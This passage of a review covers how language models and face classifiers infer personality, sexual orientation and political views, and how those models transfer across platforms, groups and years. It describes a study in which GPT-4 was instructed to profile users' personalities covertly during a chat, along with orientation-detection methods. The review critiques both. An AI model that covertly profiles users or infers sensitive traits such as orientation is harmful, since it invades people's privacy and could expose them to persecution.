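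A random draw is easy to beat because two random people typically differ more from each other than one person differs from the average. If scores follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, guessing the average for everyone gives a mean absolute error of σ × √(2/π), or about 0.80σ, while drawing a random score from the same curve gives about 1.13σ. For openness in this sample, σ was 0.62, so guessing the average gives an error of 0.49. That guess uses no information about the individual and is as accurate as GPT-4 with 870 words of the person's writing.

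The comparison favors the constant guess, which requires knowing the sample's average in advance. Average error is also a blunt measure. A correlation of 0.40 reduces the typical error by only about 8%, so a modest ability to tell people apart could go unnoticed. Di Cursi and colleagues left out correlations because they considered them less informative when scores cluster in a narrow range, but a correlation would have shown directly whether the models ranked people correctly.

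GPT-4's overall error for openness was 0.50, but it was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The model rated nearly everyone as open, and most of these Facebook users were. For other traits, it often rated people at either extreme as close to average.

Even a good predictor should show some of this pull towards the average when the evidence is weak. If the best possible predictions correlate 0.40 with the scores, people two standard deviations above the average will get predictions that average only 0.32 standard deviations above it (0.40² × 2). Finding extreme individuals requires much stronger evidence. The complaint that models make everyone sound average also applies to regressions on Likes. But a good predictor would still put extreme people on the correct side of the average more often than not, and these models often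 failed to do so.

More text didn't reliably make the models more accurate. Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the six longest texts in growing portions, and its error sometimes fell, sometimes rose and often stayed flat. The open models fluctuated more, and Gemma stopped giving valid answers beyond about 3,500 words. Zhu, Jin and Coifman had found that GPT-4o mini's correlations were higher with 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) of an interview than with 100, but no higher with the full transcript than with 1,000.

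Part of the difficulty is answering the questionnaire. When the researchers gave the models a person's actual Big Five scores instead of the posts, only GPT-4 turned them into convincingly faithful answers, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. The other three models could therefore fail even if they inferred a person's personality perfectly from the posts.

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three models are small, so this study can't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. Di Cursi and colleagues acknowledge that newer proprietary models may handle long texts and explicit profiles better.

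### Conversations with a chatbot

Unlike a reader of old posts, a chatbot can ask questions. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages each with a chatbot running on GPT-4. They randomly assigned the chatbot one of three instructions, which were to assess the user's Big Five traits through natural conversation without the user noticing, to get to know the user, or simply to be a helpful assistant. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about. Afterwards they completed the BFI-2, and GPT-4 rated each of them from the transcript.

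| Chatbot's instructions | Average correlation with self-ratings | Range across traits |
|---|---|---|
| Assess personality covertly | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.64 |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
| Helpful assistant | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.21 |

A covert assessment lasting under twenty minutes did about as well as a model trained on tens of thousands of people's Likes. Results were similar whether participants had to hold a natural conversation or could use the chatbot however they liked. Participants rated conversations with the covert assessment about as natural and pleasant as those without it.

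The difference probably arose because the chatbot prompted people to describe themselves, much as a questionnaire does. Answering a friendly question about a stressful week reveals far more about a person's neuroticism than asking for a recipe does. The result is therefore better evidence of what people will tell a chatbot than of what GPT-4 can infer from indirect cues. This is still a privacy concern, because the company that runs a chatbot also writes its instructions and could have it ask such questions.

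Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT chats from 668 people. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to sort users into three levels of each trait. It beat random guessing in multiple cases but not all. The researchers highlight extraversion, where accuracy on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44% better than the baseline. This gain is relative, so if the baseline was one in three, the model was right about 48% of the time. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, a Euronews report on the study, gives accuracies of up to 60% for agreeableness and emotional stability.

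People may also find such profiles convincing whether or not they are accurate. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas and colleagues, 2026), a model interviewed participants and wrote personality profiles of them. Participants rated these profiles as accurate as their questionnaire results. Their ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because people tend to recognise themselves in vague, flattering descriptions that could apply to anyone.

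Newer systems profile people from much longer histories. *RealCompanion* (2026) tested how well Claude, Codex and Antigravity wrote profiles of ten people from their real conversations, using an F1 score to measure how well each profile matched a reference. On profiles that covered personality, demographics and other details, the systems scored between 0.65 and 0.86 for eight people whose histories ran from about 2,700 to 123,000 tokens, and between 0.47 and 0.55 for one person with 621,000 tokens. These scores mix traits with facts, so they can't be compared with correlations against a questionnaire. For the people with the longest histories, every system filled in at least 20 of the profile's 21 personality dimensions. Given enough conversation, a model can describe every trait, including those for which it has little evidence.

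## Sexual orientation and politics from faces, and what the classifiers detect

Profile photographs are digital footprints too, and models that infer traits from faces have caused more argument than models that use Likes or posts. Much of the argument is about what the models detect. A *cue* is any feature of a record that helps a model predict a trait, such as a pair of glasses in a photograph. Some cues are only proxy cues, as Likes of liberal pages may be for openness. A *confound* is a variable that is correlated with both the trait and the record, and that a study has not separated from the trait. If the gay men in a dataset are younger than the straight men, age is a confound and smooth skin becomes a proxy cue for being gay. A model could then do well in the study but fail to distinguish gay men from straight men of the same age.

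### The 2018 study of dating photographs

Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images*, collected 35,326 photographs of white American men and women from a dating website where profiles showed whether people were gay or straight. They used VGG-Face, an existing network trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities, to turn each face into 4,096 numbers. They compressed these to 500 components by singular value decomposition, as in the 2013 study of Likes, and fitted a logistic regression with cross-validation to predict orientation.

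The model reached an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women from a single photograph, and 0.91 and 0.83 from five photographs of each person. People who judged the same photographs reached 0.61 and 0.54. The AUC here is the chance of correctly picking the gay person from a pair of one gay and one straight person, so the base-rate problem applies as it does to Likes.

The most contested part of the paper was its explanation, prenatal hormone theory. The theory attributes same-sex orientation to unusually low levels of androgens (male hormones) before birth in gay men and unusually high levels in lesbians. Androgens also shape the face, so the theory predicts slightly feminine faces in gay men and slightly masculine ones in lesbians. Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces that their model rated most likely to be gay or straight, and found this pattern. The average gay male face had a narrower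 jaw, a longer nose and a larger forehead than the average straight one. The researchers also built a model that used only the positions of points on the face, such as the jawline and the corners of the mouth. Using only the outline of the face, which is hard to change by grooming, it reached an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women.

They trained another network to estimate how likely each face was to be a woman's and used that likelihood as a score for facial femininity, as *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* describes. That score is an unreliable measure of bone structure, since makeup and eyebrows also help to tell women from men in dating photographs.

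In *Author Note*, a long reply to critics of their paper, Kosinski and Wang play down the theory. They write that the study was never about the origins of sexual orientation, and that agreement with a theory does not prove it. Yet in the same reply they cite agreement with the theory, "perhaps most importantly", as a reason to believe that the classifier detects only faces.

The dispute mixed up three questions: whether photographs predict sexual orientation, why they do, and whether they would for someone who hides it. There is good evidence that they predict it, mixed evidence about why, and almost no evidence about people who hide their orientation.

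### Eyeshadow, beards and camera angle

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argued in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that the classifier had learned how gay and straight people present themselves. Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell were machine learning researchers at Google, and Todorov was a Princeton psychologist who studies first impressions. They surveyed 8,000 Americans through an online work platform, asking 77 yes-or-no questions on topics including eyeshadow, glasses, beards and sexual orientation.

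Their simplest classifier used the answer to one question, whether a woman wore eyeshadow. Given a lesbian and a straight woman, it guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and chose at random if both or neither did. It was right 63% of the time. The accuracy of a rule like this is 50% plus half the difference between the two groups, so straight women must have been about 26 percentage points more likely to wear eyeshadow. Adding six questions, about makeup in general, long hair, short hair, lipstick, liking one's looks in glasses and working outdoors, raised the accuracy to 70%. The network's accuracy from a photograph was 71%.

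A real biological difference between groups can be worthless for prediction. About 2% of the lesbians were over six feet tall, against 0.5% of the straight women, which is a physical difference rather than one of fashion. But given one woman from each group, guessing that the taller one was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time, because hardly any women in either group are that tall.

The survey provides stronger evidence about women than about men, because Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave no equivalent figure for men, the group on which the network had done best. The survey also shows only that presentation could produce this accuracy, because nobody fed the answers and the photographs to the same model.

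For men, they disputed the hormonal explanation instead. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that gay men's fainter beards might come from low exposure to androgens before birth. In the survey, straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than same-sex attracted men to have a beard, moustache or goatee, but same-sex attracted men in their forties had just as much facial hair as straight men. Fashion could easily explain this difference between age groups, but such hormone exposure should not produce it. Wang and Kosinski had also linked straight men's darker faces to testosterone, but straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors, which could also darken their skin.

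None of this explains the results of the model that used only the positions of facial points, which can't detect a tan. The critics suggested that camera angle could explain them. A photograph from slightly below enlarges the chin, shortens the nose and shrinks the forehead, and the average straight man's face differed from the average gay man's in the same ways. They suggested that straight men tend to hold the phone low and straight women tend to hold it high, while gay men and lesbians tend to shoot from straight ahead. The nostrils in the averaged faces fit this explanation, since nostrils show more when the camera is low.

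Kosinski and Wang answered that VGG-Face had learned to recognise the same person across many pictures, so it should concentrate on features that don't change from one picture to the next. That is a reasonable expectation, but the network's numbers still contain information about smiles and head angles, which a regression can use. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reported tests by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, in which a classifier using those numbers told happy faces from neutral ones 92% of the time and picked out every face turned to the right among 576.

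Kosinski and Wang also pointed out that their classifier worked on Facebook photographs of openly gay men, so its accuracy wasn't a quirk of one dating site. The classifier could still have been detecting how the men presented themselves, because people choose their Facebook photographs too.

### Tests on new photographs

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, repeated the work on 20,910 photographs from three dating sites, covering many countries and more than one race. The same kind of network could again predict sexual orientation from one photograph, with an AUC of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women, although the original study had predicted it better for men. The outline of the face was at least as predictive as any other part in the original study, but it was among the least predictive in Leuner's data, where the eyes were the most predictive.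 If hormones had shaped the jaw, the jaw should have been informative in both datasets.

Leuner then tried to find out what the models relied on. Balancing the men so that half of each group had facial hair left the AUC at 0.67, and so did balancing for glasses. Neither feature alone explains the result for men. Leuner could not run the glasses check on women because only 4% of the straight women wore glasses, compared with 20% of the gay women.

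The test of the camera-angle theory is harder to interpret. Leuner found no strong correlation between orientation and head angle, and concluded that angle was not the explanation. But the thesis had already excluded photographs with the head tipped up or down by more than 10 degrees, which removed the steepest selfies (the 2018 study had a similar filter). Some of the remaining correlations were also not negligible. Sideways tilt correlated 0.16 with orientation among men, which, assuming a normal distribution, would distinguish a gay man from a straight man about 59% of the time. Up-and-down angle correlated 0.10 among women, which would distinguish a lesbian from a straight woman about 56% of the time. A model can combine several such weak cues.

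Leuner also tested what happens when people change their presentation. The critics had photographed themselves twice, once in a stereotypically straight style and once in a stereotypically gay one, changing the camera angle, glasses, facial hair and makeup. All three models gave each person the same label both times. Leuner put the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 512, but that figure treats every label as an independent coin toss, even though the models shared the same training photographs. A model that labelled nearly everyone straight would also pass. The test is weak evidence because it used only six pictures of three people.

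Leuner blurred each face into a grid of 25 blocks of colour, in which no facial feature is visible, and the classifier still scored 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women. The model that used the positions of facial points did no better, at 0.62 and 0.72.

The source of the photographs is a likely confound. Every straight person in the data came from one general dating site. Before filtering, about 90% of the gay men's photographs and 93% of the gay women's came from two other sites that served only gay men or only gay women. If one site compresses or brightens pictures differently, or has more users from one part of the world, a model can score well by recognising the site. Leuner raised the possibility that the sites process images differently. The thesis does not report balancing the groups by race, and skin colour remains visible after blurring.

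Dawei Wang's doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), avoided most of these problems. (He is not the Wang who co-wrote the 2018 paper.) The dissertation used data from one American dating site on 5,124 men and 10,340 women, all apparently white, and matched the gay and straight groups on age and number of photographs. Software scored each face on 12 features of presentation, including smiling, glasses and head angle. Predicting sexual orientation from these features alone gave an AUC of 0.61 for women and 0.55 for men.

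Wang then covered the middle of each picture with a growing rectangle until only a thin border remained, and separately blurred each picture until it was a single average colour. The table compares the results with those of the earlier studies, all for one photograph per person.

| What the model could use | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Face, 2018 study | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Face, Leuner | 0.68 | 0.77 |
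| 25 blocks of colour, Leuner | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Face, Dawei Wang | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Central half of the picture covered, Dawei Wang | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Outer 3% of the picture only, Dawei Wang | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| One average colour, Dawei Wang | 0.55 | 0.52 |

With the border alone, the model kept more than a third of its advantage over guessing for men. Gay men's pictures were brighter than straight men's, with the face and background brighter by about the same amount. That undercuts the idea that gay men have lighter skin because of their hormones. Gay men may instead prefer different lighting, filters or places to take a picture.

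The effects in the last rows are small, and a border of background pixels would not be enough to identify a gay man. The dissertation nevertheless calls some of these effects large or huge. It gives a standardised difference of about 2.3 for the half-covered pictures of women, but the AUC it uses there, 0.62 after averaging each woman's photographs, corresponds to a gap of only about 0.43 standard deviations between the groups.

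Wang's results with blurred pictures are also relevant to the suspected confound in Leuner's data. When Wang reduced pictures to 25 blocks, as Leuner had, the AUC was 0.56 for both sexes, well below Leuner's 0.63 and 0.72. The methods differed, since Wang enlarged the blurred pictures and ran them through VGG-Face while Leuner used the colours directly, but the obvious explanation for the lower AUC is that Wang used matched groups from a single site.

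Photographs predict orientation in three datasets, but nobody has reproduced the AUC of 0.81 for men from one picture. A complaint about that figure also remains unresolved. In the blog post *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman published an anonymous reanalysis of the data that Wang and Kosinski had shared. The analyst shuffled the order of the records five million times and applied the paper's procedure for selecting people each time. This always selected between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men, whereas the paper reports 3,947. After one shuffle, every AUC fell below 0.57.

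Gelman had not checked the analysis, and he found the mismatch in the counts less conclusive than its authors did. Accidentally separating the labels from the faces during the shuffle would also produce an AUC near 0.5. The independent studies are a better guide, and they suggest an AUC of about 0.65 for a single photograph of a man.

Wang's results show that presentation accounts for some of the models' accuracy, but neither replication can show that face shape accounts for any of it. Wang says dating photographs are unfit for studying face shape and recommends pictures taken under controlled conditions. Research on political orientation has gone further toward using such pictures.

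### Political orientation, online and in the laboratory

In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, Kosinski (2021) applied the same method to profile pictures of more than a million people on Facebook and a dating site. The model distinguished a liberal from a conservative in 72% of pairs, and in 69% when the two people had the same age, gender and ethnicity, so demographics were not the main cue. But people had chosen these pictures themselves and could vary their beards, smiles and backgrounds, which had also complicated the study of sexual orientation.

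Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, controlled how participants presented themselves. They photographed 591 people at a private American university, most of them in their early twenties. Participants wore a black T-shirt, took off their jewellery, shaved any facial hair and wiped their faces until a fresh wipe came away clean. Hair ties and a headband held their hair back. They sat upright in front of a neutral background, relaxed their faces and looked straight into the lens. Their answers to five questions about their voting and political views gave a score with a reliability (alpha) of 0.94, so questionnaire error is hardly an issue.

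A newer face-recognition network turned each face into 256 numbers. A LASSO regression fitted to everyone else's data then predicted each person's score from those numbers.

| Information used | Correlation with political score |
|---|---|
| Age, gender and ethnicity | 0.23 |
| Face | 0.21 |
| Face, predicting only what demographics leave unexplained | 0.22 |
| Face and demographics together | 0.31 |

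The third row matters most because it shows that the face carried some information about politics beyond age, gender and perceived ethnicity, and beyond clothes, makeup and hair. By the median-split formula, a correlation of 0.22 puts about 57 people in 100 on the correct side of the middle, and 0.31 puts 60 there. The researchers compare 0.22 with how well job interviews predict success at work. The effect is real but would be useless for judging one student.

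The 72% from profile pictures corresponds to a correlation of 0.38, which fell by almost half, to 0.22, in the laboratory. Kosinski and colleagues give two reasons for the drop, the loss of presentation cues and the much smaller training sample, but the design can't separate their effects. The results therefore don't show that presentation explains the whole drop, or that 0.22 is the most a face can reveal.

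The abstract reports that human judges did as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21, but much of the human figure is probably luck. Each of 1,026 online workers rated five faces. A single worker's rating correlated 0.02 with the pictured person's own score, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The 0.21 comes from averaging 11 workers' ratings for each of the 145 faces that had that many, and it was the highest of 15 such figures. With 12 workers the correlation was 0.16, and with 13 it was 0.02. Averaging 11 people's ratings can raise a correlation by a factor of at most √11, or about 3.3, so ratings that each correlate 0.02 should give no more than 0.07, though the workers may have been a bit better than their 0.02.

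To test whether the result held outside the laboratory, the researchers applied a model trained on the laboratory pictures to official portraits of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.13 with the politicians' orientation, which is enough to tell a liberal from a conservative in about 57% of pairs. The correlation was 0.15 in the United States and Canada and 0.08 in Britain. These correlations are weak, but a model trained on students with scrubbed faces had little chance to learn how politicians dress for a portrait, so they are decent evidence that the laboratory finding was not a fluke.

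What the model detected is less clear. Covering the background or hair made almost no difference to its predictions, and neither eye colour nor skin colour was related to politics. After allowing for age and gender, the only facial measurement related to politics was the size of the lower face, which was slightly smaller in liberals (a correlation of −0.14). Ancestry is a possible confound. The study recorded ethnicity only as "Caucasian" or not, based on three assistants' impressions. The results hardly changed among white participants alone, but white Americans of different ancestry can differ in both looks and politics, and the study did not measure their ancestry.

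A stable facial feature also needn't be inborn. The researchers list several ways a link between faces and politics might arise. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until the person becomes so. Genes or upbringing may influence both face and politics. Habits may also change the face, as when years of smiling produce wrinkles or diet alters facial fat. The laboratory study makes it likely that some such link exists, but it doesn't support any one explanation over the others.

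The evidence on personality looks similar. In *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, Kachur and colleagues (2020) had 12,447 volunteers upload photographs and fill in a questionnaire. Their networks' estimates correlated with the self-ratings at about 0.24 on average, lower than the usual correlation for Likes. The photographs were again the volunteers' own, and Kachur and colleagues did not claim that facial structure accounted for everything the networks found.

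### People who hide the trait

As in the studies of Likes, the labels for orientation came from people who had declared it, so people who hide theirs are missing from the data. Whether the classifiers would work on them depends on which cues the classifiers use.

If the cues are signals that people send on purpose, someone hiding their orientation will send fewer of them. A little evidence from human judges supports this. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an early study in which people identified gay men from photographs with about 58% accuracy, which fell to 52% with Facebook pictures that the men's friends had posted. They also cite studies in which judges did no better than chance when the pictures were taken under controlled conditions. Other psychologists dispute that reading, and *evidence for the absence of stimulus quality differences in tests* counts roughly 22 articles since 2007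 in which people did better than chance from photographs of faces or parts of faces.

Kosinski and Wang's main defence is that even if the differences come entirely from grooming and lifestyle, the threat to privacy remains, because many of these choices are unconscious and removing the traces might mean changing how one lives. Dawei Wang reaches a similar conclusion in the published version of the study, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), which warns that masking or blurring one's face does not fully remove the information. The argument is right but limited, because the men whose bright backgrounds revealed their orientation were openly looking for men. A closeted man on a site for straight people may choose his pictures to suit that audience, knowingly or not.

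Fixed facial features are the only cues certain to remain when people hide their orientation, and the evidence that any such feature indicates orientation is poor. Repeating the laboratory procedure with gay and straight volunteers would help settle whether one does, though these volunteers would also be people willing to tell a researcher their orientation. A more direct test would use pictures that people posted before they came out. Until someone runs such a test, the accuracy for people who hide their orientation is unknown, and the published figures are best treated as an upper limit.

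These classifiers could cause harm even if it remains unclear what they detect. Todorov has argued that even discussing such algorithms might encourage repressive governments to try them, and Leuner notes that at least eight countries punish homosexuality or homosexual acts with death. The tools are also widely available. The 2018 study used a free face recognition network and a simple regression, and any organisation that runs face recognition already produces the kind of numbers the regression used.

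### The European Union's ban

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data comes from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and includes facial images. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers both selling and using such a system, regardless of its accuracy. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and some categorisation in law enforcement, and the Act as a whole does not cover systems built solely for scientific research. Personality is not among the listed attributes. Likes are not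 biometric data, so inferring sexual orientation from them falls under the Union's general data protection law instead.

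## Whether trained models work on other platforms, populations and years

Most accuracy figures for predictions from Likes, posts and faces come from cross-validation, which tests a model on people who used the same service in the same years as the training sample and usually joined the study in the same way. A company that applies such a model will have different users, often on another service and some years later. A model's performance under such changes, which researchers call its *transfer*, is usually worse than the published figure.

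### Why accuracy falls

One reason is that the mix of people differs. The volunteers whose Likes Kosinski and colleagues analysed in 2013 were 25.6 years old on average, 62% of them were women, and 65% of those with a recorded political view were liberal. They had also chosen to use a personality quiz app. A model with perfectly good weights can look worse among people who resemble each other more, because it has smaller differences to detect. Suppose its predictions vary only a fraction *u* as much in the new group, while the weights stay right and the errors stay the same size. A correlation of *r* then becomes

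r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.43 and u = 0.75, it falls to 0.34. In a more varied group it would rise.

The link between a cue and a trait can also change. Kosinski and colleagues list "No H8 Campaign", which opposed California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage, among the good predictors of male homosexuality. One of their best predictors of high intelligence was *The Colbert Report*, an American satirical programme that ended in 2014. Someone who joined Facebook in Brazil in 2020 had little reason to Like either page. Some links may also have begun by chance. Lee and colleagues cite research in which small early differences between groups grow as people copy those around them. If a link began this way, there is no reason to expect it in another country.

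Finally, platforms record different acts, and a platform can change what an act means. Likes of Facebook pages were public until Facebook made them private by default soon after the 2013 study appeared, as Stillwell and Kosinski recount on their *myPersonality Project website* (2015). Unlike a private Like, a public one is partly a display to friends. Users also Like pages created after the model was trained, for which it has no weights. If half of a typical user's 68 Likes are for such pages, the curve fitted earlier to the 2015 results predicts a correlation of 0.38 instead of 0.44, even if the other Likes keep their meaning.

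### A Like that loses its value

Suppose half of a service's users score 42 on openness and half score 28, so the average is 35 and the standard deviation is 7. In 2011, 40% of the high scorers and 10% of the low scorers Like a little-known band. The same percentages Like an art museum, and within each half the two Likes are unrelated. Regression then gives

openness = 32.5 + 5 × band + 5 × museum

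where each cue is 1 for a Like and 0 otherwise. By 2016 the band has had a worldwide hit, and 60% of both halves Like it. The museum's following has not changed.

| | 2011 formula in 2011 | 2011 formula in 2016 | Formula refitted in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with openness | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Typical error (points) | 6.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Average prediction | 35 | 36.75 | 35 |

The old formula now does worse than predicting 35 for everyone, which gives a typical error of 7 points. Users who Like only the band get a prediction of 37.5 in both years, but their true average falls from 38.2 to 33.6. Refitting drops the band and gives 33.6 + 5.6 × museum. This restores only part of the accuracy, because Liking the band no longer gives any information about openness.

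A real model spreads its weights over thousands of pages, so one hit song would reduce its accuracy far less. But the link between liking a page and having a trait can change for thousands of pages at once, and nobody notices unless some users fill in a new questionnaire.

### Tests on another platform

Novikov and colleagues' review described only five tests of a model outside its original domain. The worst result came from *Automatic Extraction of Personality from Text* (2019), in which Akrami and colleagues trained a model on forum posts that psychology students had rated for personality, then tested it on two sets of texts whose writers had rated themselves. The variance explained (R²) was below zero for every prediction, so the model did worse than giving everyone the average, as the 2011 formula did in 2016. The test changed both the kind of text and the kind of rating, so it can't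 show which change caused the poor result.

An and Levitan trained models on Facebook posts and tested them on transcribed recordings, and also did the reverse. Accuracy fell from 67% to 60% in one case and from 61% to 53% in the other, which was no worse than the baseline.

Studies that follow the same people across platforms are more informative because the mix of people stays constant. Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, collected the Facebook updates and text messages of 120 American adults. They wrote about leisure and good feelings on Facebook, and confirmed plans by text message. Guntuku, Buffone and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Measuring Psychological Stress Using Social Media*, collected the Facebook and Twitter posts of 601 Americans who used both. The table gives the share of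 people classified correctly for gender, and correlations with self-reports for everything else.

| Attribute and other platform | Facebook-trained, tested on Facebook | Facebook-trained, tested on the other platform | Trained and tested on the other platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, text messages | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gender, text messages | 75% | 63% | 74% |
| Depression, text messages | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
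| Stress, Twitter, word categories | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Stress, Twitter, topics | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The last column matters because some platforms contain less information than others. A topic-based model of stress trained on Facebook loses half its correlation when applied to Twitter, but a model trained on Twitter does hardly better there, so most of the loss comes from the platform rather than from moving the model. Jaidka, Guntuku and Ungar (2018), in *Facebook versus Twitter*, attributed part of Facebook's advantage to the amount of text, since the two platforms predicted traits equally well from equal amounts. For age and gender, however, the Facebook-trained models did clearly worse on text messages than models trained on text messages. Their 63% accuracy for gender was below the 69% that calling everyone a woman would have scored in that sample.

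Liu and colleagues also tested models that earlier researchers had trained on other Facebook users. On the Facebook updates, these models did about as well as in their original studies, which is good evidence that they can transfer to new people on the same platform. On text messages, the correlation for age fell from 0.68 to 0.45 and accuracy for gender fell from 91% to 80%. The other six comparisons showed no statistically significant drop, and Liu and colleagues conclude that Facebook models are suitable for text messages. That is too confident for a sample of 120. The correlation for one depression model fell from 0.25 to 0.08, and even that drop was not statistically significant. In a sample this size, a measured correlation of 0.29 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.45.

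Researchers can recover some of the accuracy that a model loses on a new platform. Guntuku and colleagues used *transfer component analysis*, which transforms the data from both platforms to make their distributions more similar and needs no questionnaire scores from the new platform. The correlation on Twitter rose from 0.23 to 0.27 for word categories and from 0.15 to 0.18 for topics. Predictions based only on age, gender and race reached 0.25.

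### Other languages and groups

Direct tests across countries are rarer. The model of political orientation trained on American students' faces worked less well on British politicians than on American and Canadian ones. For language, Novikov and colleagues describe a cross-language model by Siddique and Fung, which used word embeddings that place words from two languages in one space. It beat the single-language model on three of the five traits, so predictions can still work across languages.

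Accuracy can also differ between groups within a single sample. Gladstone and colleagues inferred personality from spending records and found that accuracy did not vary with age, salary or total spending, but was lower for people in highly deprived areas. A company that applied such a model mainly in deprived areas would get less accurate predictions than the published average.

Datasets can also differ in how they define personality. *Large-Language-Models-as-a-Judge in Theory-Agnostic Adaptive Metric-Alignment for Prototypical Networks in Personality Recognition* (2026) reports a significant drop in performance when a model trained on student essays was tested on social media posts, or vice versa. The two datasets are based on different personality theories, so part of the drop may come from the labels. With a different training method, a model trained on the posts worked on the essays,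 but one trained on the essays did not work on the posts, perhaps because the posts are more varied.

### Tests across years

Jaidka, Chhaya and Ungar (2018), in *Diachronic degradation of language models*, followed 554 American Twitter users who posted in every year from 2011 to 2015. They trained models to predict age and gender from one year's tweets and tested them on tweets from each of the other years. Accuracy for gender dropped by about 7 to 12% when the training and test years differed. Older models tended to overestimate users' ages on newer tweets, and the errors were largest for people born between 1992 and 1997. The language of people in their late teens and early twenties changed every year, while that of people in their late thirties changed very little.

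In 2011, talk of tiredness, sleep and swearing pointed to an older user, but by 2015 it pointed to a younger one. Talk of software and professional skills shifted from pointing to a younger user to pointing to an older one. Topics such as proms and hairstyles no longer marked women, and government and money no longer marked men. Individual reversals are weak evidence, because a regression on many overlapping topics can shift weight from one to another by chance. Part of the change also came from users continuing to discuss the same topics as they grew older, and the change was smaller when the researchers compared people of the same ages. The loss of accuracy within a few years is stronger evidence.

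Marengo and Settanni's study of 601 Italian Facebook users covers a longer period. Participants filled in a ten-item Big Five questionnaire in 2018, and the researchers compared the scores with the pages each participant had Liked in each of the previous ten years. The participants had Liked 434,252 different pages, so the researchers replaced each page with its Facebook category, such as "Musician/band", and grouped the categories into 20 topics.

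The average correlations over the decade were small:

- Conscientious people Liked fewer pages about music and entertainment (−0.15) and games (−0.14).
- Open people Liked more pages about art and culture (0.11).
- Extraverts Liked more pages about nightclubs (0.12) and restaurants (0.10).
- Agreeableness and emotional stability had no average correlation as large as 0.10 with any topic.

Controlling for age, gender and education hardly changed these figures. However, the topic scores were counts of Likes, and conscientious people Liked fewer pages of every kind (−0.15), so the links with conscientiousness may mostly reflect how few pages they Liked overall.

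Marengo and Settanni describe the correlations as remarkably stable, except for openness, which correlated more strongly with recent Likes. They suggest this is because open people keep looking for new interests. Another possible reason is that participants averaged only 26 Likes in the earliest year, against 85 in the year of the questionnaire, and fewer Likes make a noisier measure. The earliest Likes also came largely from teenagers and children, because 45% of the participants were 25 or younger in 2018.

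The evidence for stability is weaker than it sounds. The researchers compared every pair of years and used a strict significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons. By the usual formula for correlations from separate samples, two correlations would have to differ by about 0.19 to pass that threshold, so a correlation of 0.15 could fall to zero without the test detecting it.

The study also didn't train a model on one year and apply it to another. Its categories are much broader than the individual pages in the 2013 model, so they probably stay useful for longer. If fans of one band move on to another, their Likes still fall under "Musician/band", but the weight on the first band's page becomes outdated. However, broad categories reveal little about any one person, as the correlations of 0.10 to 0.15 confirm. Old Likes seem to keep some connection with personality, but a formula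 fitted to them may become less accurate.

### One dataset behind much of the field

Repeating the original studies of Likes on new data would test how well their models transfer, but many of those studies share one source, the myPersonality app. David Stillwell created the app in 2007, and Kosinski joined the project in 2009. Six million people took one of its questionnaires before it closed in 2012, and about 40% agreed to donate their Facebook data. Both the 2013 and the 2015 studies of Likes used these data, as did most of the studies in Marengo and Montag's meta-analysis. The best-known study of posts, *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, started from 19 million status updates by 136,000 of the same volunteers.

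Researchers have often reused parts of the data. Novikov and colleagues found that almost 30 of the 220 papers they examined relied on one released subset of 250 users. In *Inferring the Demographics of Search Users*, Bi, Shokouhi and colleagues trained models on myPersonality Likes and used them to infer age, gender, politics and religion from search histories. Even the tests on Twitter used word clusters that earlier researchers had built from some 18 to 20 million Facebook updates to represent text.

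How unusual the volunteers were is disputed. *A prediction-focused approach to personality modeling* calls them relatively representative of the population, but the 2013 sample had an average age of 25.6, so it is hard to accept that they represented adults in general. The University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre argues that the volunteers answered carefully because feedback on their results was their only reward. That would make the questionnaire scores more accurate, but also make the volunteers less like people with no interest in personality tests.

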